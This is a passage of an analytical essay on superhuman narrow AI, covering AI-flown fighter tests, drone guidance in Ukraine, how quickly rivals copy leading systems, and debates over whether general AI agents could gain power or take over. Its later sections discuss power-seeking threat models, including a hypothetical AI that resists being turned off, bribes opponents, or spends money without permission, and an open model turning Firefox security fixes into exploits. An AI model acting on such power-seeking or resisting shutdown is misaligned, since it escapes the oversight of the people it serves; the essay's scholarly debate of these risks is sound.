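Helsing (2025) says that Centaur flew a Gripen E through complex manoeuvres over the Baltic Sea and told the pilot when to fire, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. On 3 June 2025, the Gripen E faced a crewed Gripen D, and the missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Saab and Helsing count three flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) says the first two were "via a simulator", which may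 mean only that the opponent was simulated.

| | AlphaDogfight, 2020 | X-62A, 2023–24 | Gripen E, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Simulated | Real, with safety pilots | Real, with a pilot who decided when to fire |
| Source of data on the opponent | The simulator | The opposing aircraft | The Gripen's own sensors |
| Weapons | Simulated gun | Simulated gun and short-range missiles | Simulated long-range missiles |
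| Published result | 5–0 to the AI | No scores; Kendall called it roughly even | None |

The published results became vaguer as the tests became more realistic. Centaur's use of the Gripen's own sensors is the most important advance in the table because it removes an advantage AI had had since 2020. But neither Helsing nor Saab appears to have published how often Centaur would have won.

### Buying aircraft that need no pilot

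The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. In June 2026 the service ordered production of two models, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counts six firms competing to supply the software, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) mentions a continuing contest with three other firms.

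On 15 July 2026 a prototype of the FQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) says that Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot. The test showed that the aircraft can launch a missile under human control, but not that it can find a hiding enemy or survive one that shoots back.

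In September the Air Force said it wanted at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026). It had earlier talked of at least 1,000, then cut the first phase to 100–150, and by June 2026 planned for just over 150 by the end of the decade (Báo Mới, *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*, 2026). For 2027 it has asked Congress for about $1 billion to buy CCAs, roughly 3% of its budget for buying aircraft, and another $1.37 billion for research and development.

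The Air Force has aimed to pay about $20 million for each Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), around a quarter of the price of an F-35A. By Lanchester's square law, four aircraft that can all find and shoot the enemy are a match for one that is sixteen times as effective. A CCA also doesn't need a pilot, and RAND researchers estimated in 2019 that training a basic F-16 pilot cost the Air Force about $5.6 million. The case for the CCA depends more on price and numbers than on outflying people, so an AI somewhat worse than a good pilot could still be worth having. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in 2024 that CCAs could fight at close range but were oriented more towards long-range attack.

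Nobody has tested this case in war. Cheap aircraft are of little use if the enemy destroys them on the ground, they run out of missiles, or jamming cuts them off from the person who has to authorise each shot. Jammed aircraft could keep flying, but under the Air Force's current rules they could not fire.

### Small drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides attack vehicles and soldiers with small explosive drones that an operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The operator often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, because the drone drops behind trees or hills or comes within range of a jammer. Terminal guidance software can steer the drone for those last few seconds. The operator marks the target on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it without needing a signal. A skilled operator with a clear picture may do just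 as well, so the software isn't superhuman, but it is much better than an operator who can't see.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave hit rates in a March 2025 study of Ukraine's use of AI in war. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, gave his to Reuters in October 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London reported in February 2025 how many drones reach their targets.

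| Source | Usual hit rate | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Makarchuk | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach the target | No figure |

By Bondar's figures, an army needs about seven ordinary drones for each hit but only one or two guided ones. If ordinary drones hit 40% of the time instead, it needs two and a half of them, and guidance only halves the number. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, in which the same units fly both kinds of drone against similar targets. Brave1 exists to promote Ukrainian technology, and the units that receive new equipment first may already be better than average. Watling and Reynolds also found that most drones that hit armoured vehicles fail to destroy them.

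Guided drones were also too rare to change much in 2024. Bondar says Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance that year, out of nearly 2 million. If all of them had flown, and guidance had raised the hit rate from 15% to 75%, it would have added 6,000 hits. The whole fleet would have scored about 300,000 hits without guidance, so the increase would have been about 2%.

At about the same time, Russia found an answer to jamming that didn't need AI. In 2024 its units began flying drones that send video through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind them and can't be jammed. By that autumn they were using these drones heavily against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine was soon making its own. Russia was also working on automatic guidance. Videos from 2023 seemed to show its larger Lancet drone locking on to targets automatically, and in June 2025 Ukrainian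 military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets by itself. Both sides hung nets over roads and welded cages onto vehicles, which work against drones however they are guided.

Ukraine's lead in terminal guidance, if it had one, therefore lasted about a year at most. Drones as a whole have made a far larger difference. Watling and Reynolds attribute 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones, most of which a person steered all the way to the target. Drones helped Ukraine hold off a larger army that had more shells, but Russia has them too, and its troops kept advancing slowly through 2025.

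### Who has gained so far?

Heron was a minor subcontractor on an Air Force drone project when it won the trials, according to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Within a year, its owners had sold it to Shield AI, which is now one of the firms developing software for the CCA. Investors valued Shield AI at $5.3 billion in March 2025, but it also sells reconnaissance drones, so only part of that value can come from dogfighting. Helsing was reportedly worth €12 billion by June 2025, but it also sells other products, including attack drones to Ukraine.

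The Air Force gained a way to train an agent in a simulator, fly it safely and use the flight data to improve it. It now applies this method to tasks that matter more than gunfights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an agent that learned to evade missiles through billions of simulated missions, run in hours, before it flew on the X-62A. This is a more tangible benefit than any the Pentagon is known to have got from poker research. However, the gain is still in what the Air Force can test, and no public evidence shows that AI pilots have given any country an advantage in war.

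In August 2020 the head of DARPA's programme, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16, and that it would probably fly on an uncrewed aircraft first. The schedule for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) roughly matches his estimate. Unless a war comes sooner, the Air Force won't know until the 2030s how a large fleet of these aircraft fares against an enemy, which will also have had ten years to prepare.

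## How fast do rivals copy a superhuman system, and what can they not copy?

Rivals have usually needed far less than ten years to catch up with a superhuman system. On 18 October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned without any human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). On 2 May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a free program that used the same method, along with its trained network. Tian and Zitnick (2018) say in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that they began the work only that year.

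| First system | Rival | Months between | Did the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6½ | Beat top professionals, but never played AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero at chess, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero | No clear date | Never played AlphaZero |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | About 7 | No, but it came close |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | OpenFold, November 2022 | About 24 | Yes |
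| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 | Its makers say so, but later reviews put AlphaFold 3 ahead |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1 and ByteDance's Protenix, by November 2024 | 6 or fewer | Unclear |
| GraphCast, 2022 | The European Centre's AIFS, in official use from February 2025 | Two to three years | Entering service is not a test against GraphCast |
| TikTok's feed | Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts | No clear date | Outsiders can't test one feed against another |

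### How close were the copies?

*ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports 20 wins in 20 games against top professionals. The program is therefore superhuman, but nobody could test it against AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind never released. *Leela Zero*, a volunteer project, published code that closely followed DeepMind's paper but had no trained network, so volunteers donated computing time to train one. Its later networks became clearly stronger than ELF OpenGo, but only after years of training, partly on data from ELF's networks. ChessBase's *Leela Chess Zero* traces the chess version to DeepMind's published papers.

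RoseTTAFold's developers, led from the University of Washington, had only heard DeepMind describe AlphaFold 2 at a conference. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) say they tried many designs "in the absence of a published method". Their program beat every entrant in the 2020 contest except AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 out of 100 on one measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which estimated the figures from a chart.

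OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Ahdritz, Stepniewska-Dziubinska and colleagues posted it (*OpenFold*, 2022) 16 months after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on 90 protein segments from the next contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a gap well within the margin of error. But OpenFold depended on the original system, because about 270,000 of its training examples were structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

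The evidence that Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 is weaker. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) claims the same accuracy. But a 2026 review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 docked antibodies to their targets successfully 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, also from 2026, places Boltz-1's successor slightly below AlphaFold 3. Rivals seem able to get close to a leading system within months, but gaining the last few points of accuracy on the hardest tasks can take years.

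### Why copying was quick

DeepMind explained its methods in detail. The protein data were public, in the Protein Data Bank, and the Go data were cheap to make through self-play.

Knowing the right design also reduces how much data and computing a rival needs. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, found that their program reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its training time. A version trained on only 1,000 measured structures, less than 1% of the usual number, scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 contest after training on more than 100,000 structures, had a median score of 0.62. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, so they are only roughly comparable.

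Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, though others move towards the richest laboratories. These moves probably matter more for general models than they did for Go and proteins, where people built copies mainly from papers and talks.

### How KataGo cut the cost fiftyfold

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo on a much smaller budget. ELF ran on 2,000 graphics chips for about 13½ days, and KataGo ran on about 27 chips of the same type for 19 days:

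ELF: 2,000 × 13.5 / 365 ≈ 74 chip-years

KataGo: 27 × 19 / 365 ≈ 1.4 chip-years

Training KataGo took about a fiftieth as much chip time as training ELF. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, ELF's training would have cost $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000. KataGo won 60 to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF.

Part of the saving came from searching less than AlphaZero, which searched 800 continuations a move. Deep searches help a network learn which moves are promising, but it learns who is winning from game results, and each game has only one, so it also needs many games. At first, KataGo searched 600 positions on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest. That averages 225 positions a move, so it could play about 2.7 games with the computation needed for one game of full searches. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board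 at the end. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, the training could correct its prediction for that corner.

Wu removed six such improvements one at a time in two-day test runs. Each had cut the training needed by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and together they multiply to about 9. That leaves a factor of more than five in the fiftyfold difference unexplained. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains and that some of the rest comes from engineering. The fiftyfold figure is therefore a sound comparison of how much computing the two projects used, but it doesn't measure the effect of the six improvements alone.

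Overtaking ELF came to require little computing power, but going further still required a lot. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 chip-days, or about 41 chip-years, nearly 30 times as many as the run that beat ELF.

### What rivals could not copy

| Lead | Could rivals get the method? | What else would they need? | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
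| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Computing | Superhuman copies within months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Computing | Lasted about two years |
| X's feed | Yes, since 2023 | User records and an audience | No serious rival has come from the code |
| Google's and Meta's advertising | Partly | User records and an audience | Continues |
| Medallion | No | The method itself | More than 30 years |
| The best general models | Partly | Far more chips | A few months, renewed with each release |

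The table broadly supports the idea that lasting leads depend more on scarce assets than on algorithms. X is the most useful case because it released only its code. The two causes are hard to separate for Google and Meta, since both keep much of their software secret as well as their data.

TikTok and DeepMind's hurricane model are exceptions. TikTok broke into social media without Facebook's audience, and DeepMind's model still forecast storm tracks most accurately in September 2026, although its rivals start from the same public data. Skill at building a system can evidently be enough to keep a lead for a year or two.

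A scarce asset also protects only the company that has it. The need for laboratories, trials and approvals to bring out a new drug slows Isomorphic Labs as much as its imitators, and mostly favours established drugmakers. TSMC's factories give neither Google nor Nvidia an advantage over the other, since both use them. Chip factories do matter in competition between countries. Epoch AI says that US export controls and China's weaker chip production hold back Chinese AI companies.

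### How far behind are open general models?

General AI models have spread about as fast as the narrow systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Its May 2026 analysis compares models on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, if the best open model on 1 May only matched the best closed model of 1 January, the lag that day would be four months.

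The average lag was four months under a generous definition, which counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raises the lag to six months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match a landmark closed model, and argues that this time has halved with each generation. In its figures, the time falls from 8.5 months to either 4.8 or 6, depending on which closed model is counted as first, so "halved" overstates the drop.

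| What is compared | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, generous definition | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's index, generous definition | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI's index, strict definition | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's tests of hacking skill | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, after OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 to May 2025 | 8.5 |
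| Cloutier and colleagues, after Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, after GPT-5.2 | From December 2025 | 6 |

The hacking figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The true lag may be longer than most of these numbers suggest, because developers can tune their models to public tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so Epoch AI can't always test them.

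The leaders stay ahead because they keep releasing better models, which they have the money to do. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Poorer laboratories can make up part of the difference by training on a stronger model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes the same amount of computing several times as effective, which would not be enough to close a tenfold gap.

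### Would secrecy have protected the owners?

DeepMind chose to publish AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2, so the time rivals took to copy them may be a poor guide to how fast they could copy a company that wants to hide its method. The best evidence comes from owners who withheld something.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method about seven months after the contest, and by then RoseTTAFold had closed much but not all of the gap. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the journal's editor as saying that it accepts alternatives like pseudocode (an outline of a program in plain steps) in such cases. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use only, according to IndiaAI. By then several companies had built their own versions,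 as Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024) notes, and Boltz-1 followed the same month with a licence that allowed commercial use. Rivals built similar systems within months without the code, but they had a detailed paper to work from.

OpenAI disclosed even less about o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully catch up. An updated R1 matched the preview in May 2025 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. Once rivals see that something works, they know where to focus their effort, even if they don't know exactly how it works.

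Renaissance's Medallion fund, which doesn't sell access to its software, is the clearest case of successful secrecy. An AI company that sells access to a model lets rivals study the model's answers and train on them. It could keep its best model for its own use, as Renaissance does, but would then have to make money from it in some other way. Successful secrets are hard to count because a firm that had matched Medallion would have no reason to announce it.

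### When a few months are enough

A four-month lead matters little in weather forecasting, since a farmer can use the better forecast next season. It matters more if the leader can use its model to improve the next one faster. Suppose two companies start four months apart, and the leader's AI lets it do research s times as fast as its rival. After t months the lead, measured in months of work at the rival's pace, is

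lead = 4 + (s − 1) × t

After a year, the lead grows to 5.2 months if s is 1.1 and to 10 months if s is 1.5. The formula ignores copying, which would shrink the lead as the rival learned from each release. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

A short lead can also be decisive if one action has lasting effects. Someone who breaks into a rival's computers and copies its secrets keeps them, even if the rival's defences catch up six months later. Software updates leave an even shorter opening, because developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker who reads the code can work out how to exploit the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six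 releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The open model's half-year lag behind the best closed ones hardly helps Firefox's developers, because they have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

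## Do narrow systems tell us how powerful general AI agents would be?

A general AI agent may be able to study a browser's security fix and turn it into an attack, which a chess engine can't do however well it plays. Several writers nevertheless reason about general agents from the record of narrow systems, and they mostly conclude that even enormous skill would bring less power than people fear.

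### The argument from narrow cases

No single writer sets out the whole argument, but between them they support five steps:

1. Machines have been far better than people at some difficult mental tasks for decades.
2. These machines gained no power outside their tasks.
3. What held them back lay mostly outside the machines, in physical limits, missing knowledge, slow experiments, rivals and institutions.
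4. A general AI would face the same obstacles.
5. A general AI could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still have only modest power.

In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) traces AI's record against human champions back to 1979, when a program called BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7–1 at backgammon, a day after Villa became world champion. Walsh, who has worked on AI for 40 years, thinks that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence. He expects a general AI to have to work within existing power structures and compete with other people's AIs.

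Ted Sanders gives the most detailed account of the limits in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret way to win. He also argues that AlphaZero could not overcome a large enough handicap. He puts its Elo rating at about 3,500 and a pawn at about 200 points, so without its queen, worth nine or ten pawns, it would play at roughly 1,500. An ordinary grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

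He expects the same of a general AI. If someone asked it how to make more paperclips, it would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and a factory near its supplies, as a management consultant would. If someone asked it for a fusion power plant, it would have to run experiments and learn from them.

One result suggests that the handicap rule underestimates how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. A knight is worth about three pawns, so by Sanders's arithmetic a 3,500-rated engine without a knight should play at about 2,900. At that level, it should score about 10 points in 16 games against Hikaru Nakamura, who was rated around 2,800. The engine that played him without a knight scored 14. These were fast games, which favour machines, and a queen is a much bigger handicap. A player with only a king can't win, however skilled, but an opponent can easily misjudge how large an advantage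 is safe.

Timothy Lee of Understanding AI thinks people have drawn the wrong lessons about intelligence from chess. Its rules are simple and every piece is visible, so more computation always helps. Most important work depends more on knowledge, much of which is in the heads and private files of people in particular trades. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets and chip companies the best for designing chips, which would keep power spread out. Where nobody has the knowledge yet, people get it by trial and error, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament.

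The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear that an AI could take over the world, answered this point when Lee interviewed him. He said a sufficiently intelligent designer could look for designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. AlphaFold partly supports both men, because its predictions spare biologists some measurements but often still need lab confirmation.

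Lee also guessed that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it had absorbed what people had written. That guess now looks wrong for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor provide most of the support for the fourth step, that the obstacles would hold back a general AI too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they apply this even to an AI that improves its own design, and they don't expect such an AI to become superintelligent. They don't think AI's effects will be small, though. *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

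### People armed with narrow tools

An AI agent would also have to compete with people who have AI tools of their own. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of an agent that makes art. It would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015 but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She thinks agents would keep an edge mainly in quick, unimportant tasks. Similarly, being able to do sums in your head helps at the supermarket, but anyone buying a house will take out a calculator. Her essay lists gaps in the usual case for AI risk, which she still considers a reasonable concern.

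In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to be superb at work that someone can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. But a ten-year strategy depends on the reactions of many people and on chance. As with the weather, sophisticated predictions beat simple ones only up to some point in the future, after which neither is better than a long-run average. If so, the AI chief executive would have little advantage over the human one.

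Barak and Edelman support this with results from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Grace makes a similar point with estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average IQ.

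These figures are weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select people by examination and company boards mostly don't, so the Swedish figures partly reflect how each profession recruits. They are also little help in predicting how much power someone would gain if they could read every document in the company overnight.

The history of chess counts against the idea that people with tools will keep up with AI, because human partners eventually only made engines play worse. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that the human in such a team is probably unnecessary now. They would have to reply that a chess game is short and has an exact result, unlike a company's strategy. Their argument then depends on how much of the work that brings power is like chess. One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule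 out every such strategy.

### What the narrow systems lacked

The main objection to the argument from narrow cases is that these systems never had a chance to gain power. They had no goals beyond their tasks, no knowledge of the world and only one way to act.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits its argument about dangerous AI to systems with three properties. They are better than the best people at something that brings power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to include what they could do if they had power over people. The table roughly applies this test to some of the cases.

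| System | Superhuman at something that brings power? | Makes and carries out plans? | Understands what power would gain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No | Only moves in a game | No |
| AlphaFold | Perhaps, through drugs | No | No |
| A trading program | Yes | Only orders to buy and sell | No |
| Meta's recommender | Yes | Barely, since it chooses posts and ads one screen at a time | No |
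| Heron's dogfighting agent | Barely | Only manoeuvres | No |
| A general agent in 2026 | In some fields, such as programming | Yes, for hours at a time | Yes, well enough to explain it |

None of the narrow systems has all three properties, so Carlsmith would not have expected any of them to seek power. In a passage quoted in *ai is not normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", so their framework gives little weight to the difference between narrow systems and agents. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* treats that difference as decisive, because a system that plans to kill is a very different danger from one that kills by accident or misuse. The post also says that no existing AI makes new plans with its own intermediate goals, which is no longer true.

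Bostrom and others argue that an intelligent agent would pursue aims such as staying in operation, improving itself and acquiring resources whatever its final goal, because these help with almost any goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who doubt this idea, illustrate it with an imaginary superintelligence that wants to win at Go. It might rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or stop people turning it off. AlphaZero has the same goal in some sense, but it can only consider where to put a stone.

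An agent's incentive to seek power also depends on how far into the future its goals extend. Grace points out that a person who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend time raising money for better chess lessons. She adds that achieving most human goals by taking over the world would take an absurd amount of resources. An AI might need fewer, but she doesn't think anyone has shown that it would need few enough to make this worthwhile.

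### One meaning of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon think the case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the first premise of their version of the case as the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers all the abilities people have, including moral reasoning, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They argue that an AI with general intelligence could reflect on a terrible goal and give it up.

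Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips and considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge the change only by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its current goal will usually produce more, so it does not switch. Häggström concedes that this reasoning may fail if there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise and follow.

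If Häggström is right, the important ability is achieving goals in a wide range of settings. Stockfish has almost none of that ability, because it can achieve nothing away from the chessboard, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that a system with a great deal of it would be harmless. Sanders, however, claims that the world limits what any intelligence can do with the resources it has, whatever its goals, so a paperclip maximiser would face those limits too.

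### Do richer domains leave more room for surprise?

Sanders's post drew a different objection in the comments, based on how much strong play surprises people in different games. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, and its moves look ordinary. In chess, AlphaZero wins nearly every game against people, but experts can usually see why its moves make sense. Go has far more possible positions, and the best programs surprised people more there. If this pattern continues, a superintelligence could surprise people much more in the real world, which has more possible moves than any game.

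The record of human play supports the comparison between chess and Go. Professional Go players improved abruptly once they had superhuman programs to study with, while chess professionals improved more gradually.

But a richer domain is also harder to learn. Even KataGo's practice games left it with a weakness that amateurs can exploit. A general agent can't practise wars or elections millions of times, so it would have to get its surprising ideas mainly from reading and reasoning. General models have produced new results in mathematics this way, but a proof's correctness, unlike a war plan's success, doesn't depend on anything outside it.

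### Why tools tend to become agents

If agency made the difference, people could in principle keep AI safe by building only tools, which answer questions and leave the decisions to people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will prevent this. Suppose a person has to approve each order from a trading program, and that approval takes up half the time of each trade. Even an infinitely fast program could then only halve that time, and a rival that removes the person will beat the firm to every trade.

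Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent that can do nothing when that is best should always be at least as good as a tool. It can also choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, which helps it learn.

Two shorter arguments support the same conclusion. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, the best plan will often be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of those resources. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them. By 2026 every leading AI company was selling agents.

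Gwern's claim that an agent is never worse than a tool holds only if the agent refrains from acting when it should, and Knight Capital's program didn't. Grace expects distrust to slow agents down wherever mistakes are expensive, because employers often prefer a worker who reliably follows the rules to one who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways. She thinks the most profitable AI may therefore be one that achieves much of what its user wants without relentlessly seeking new ways to do it.

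Both pressures exist, and which is stronger probably depends on the task. Fast traders removed people from individual trades long ago, whereas the US Air Force still requires a person to authorise each missile shot. That rule could become harder to keep if an enemy jams the Air Force's radio links.

### The companies had goals

People who think the narrow cases are informative have a strong reply to the point about agency. Although AlphaFold had no goals, it belonged to Alphabet, which had goals, money, lawyers, thousands of engineers and the freedom to use AlphaFold's predictions for any purpose it liked. The same was true of Meta with its recommender and Renaissance with its trading programs. Each company together with its software had all three of Carlsmith's properties. If superhuman skill in one field turned easily into power in others, these companies should have gained that power.

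The companies that own these systems have mostly run into limits. Renaissance couldn't enlarge its best fund, Alphabet's drug company has to wait for clinical trials like any other, and even Meta and ByteDance had to make concessions to governments.

Grace rewrites the standard argument for existential risk with "corporations" in place of "superhuman AI systems". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what most people want, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual. By the same argument, they would destroy humanity, which few people expect. Corporations do cause serious problems, but governments and other organisations keep them more or less under control. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous has to explain what is different about it. Grace mentions possible answers, such as that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or consistent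 enough.

Both answers seem reasonable. A third is that a company with one superhuman system is still ordinary in everything else it does. Suppose a project has ten steps that take equal time. By the formula in the section on AlphaFold, making one step ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.1. Making nine steps ten times faster speeds it up by a factor of 5.3, and doing the same for all ten speeds it up by a factor of 10. Alphabet, with AlphaFold, was like a company that had sped up one step. A company whose agents could do most of the steps would gain much more from the same improvement in each.

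The record of those who own superhuman narrow systems is therefore good evidence that one superhuman skill adds only a little to an ordinary organisation's power, except where the skill acts directly on money or an audience. It is much weaker evidence about an organisation in which AI does nearly everything.

### Which bottlenecks could a general agent remove?

A general agent could combine skills that now belong to separate systems. It might read the medical literature to judge whether a protein matters in a disease, choose molecules to test and order them from a supplier, none of which AlphaFold can do.

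A general agent could also look for another route when one is blocked. Medallion's software can't do anything about the fund's size limit. Liang Wenfeng got past a similar limit by using trading profits to found an AI company, a plan no trading program could have produced. A general agent might produce one, though it would still need someone's permission to spend the money, or a way to spend it without permission.

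An agent could also act without waiting for staff. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will want this. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they expect a growing share of human work to be directing and controlling AI. If owners did remove people, only some of the bottlenecks in earlier cases would disappear quickly.

| Bottleneck | Where it appeared | Could a general agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
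| People must read, approve or carry out the output | Weather warnings, drug design | Largely, if they let it |
| Choosing which protein to target | Drugs | Partly, by combining evidence, but much of the biology is unknown |
| Laboratory experiments | Drugs | Partly, with robots |
| Watching how patients respond | Drugs | Hardly, since some effects take years to appear |
| A fund's own orders move prices | Trading | No, but it could look for other ways to earn money |
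| An audience and its data | Advertising | Only slowly, or by buying a company that has them |
| Numbers of aircraft and missiles | Air combat | Only by building more |
| Courts and governments | TikTok, Jane Street in India | Not directly, though it could lobby, persuade or evade them |

Physical work may become easier to automate than the table suggests. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes NVIDIA software called ENPIRE that lets robots try something, look at the result and try again, as software agents do with code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees it as a hint of how a superintelligence might try to act in the physical world. Such robots could remove the wait for a technician, but cell cultures would still take just as long to grow.

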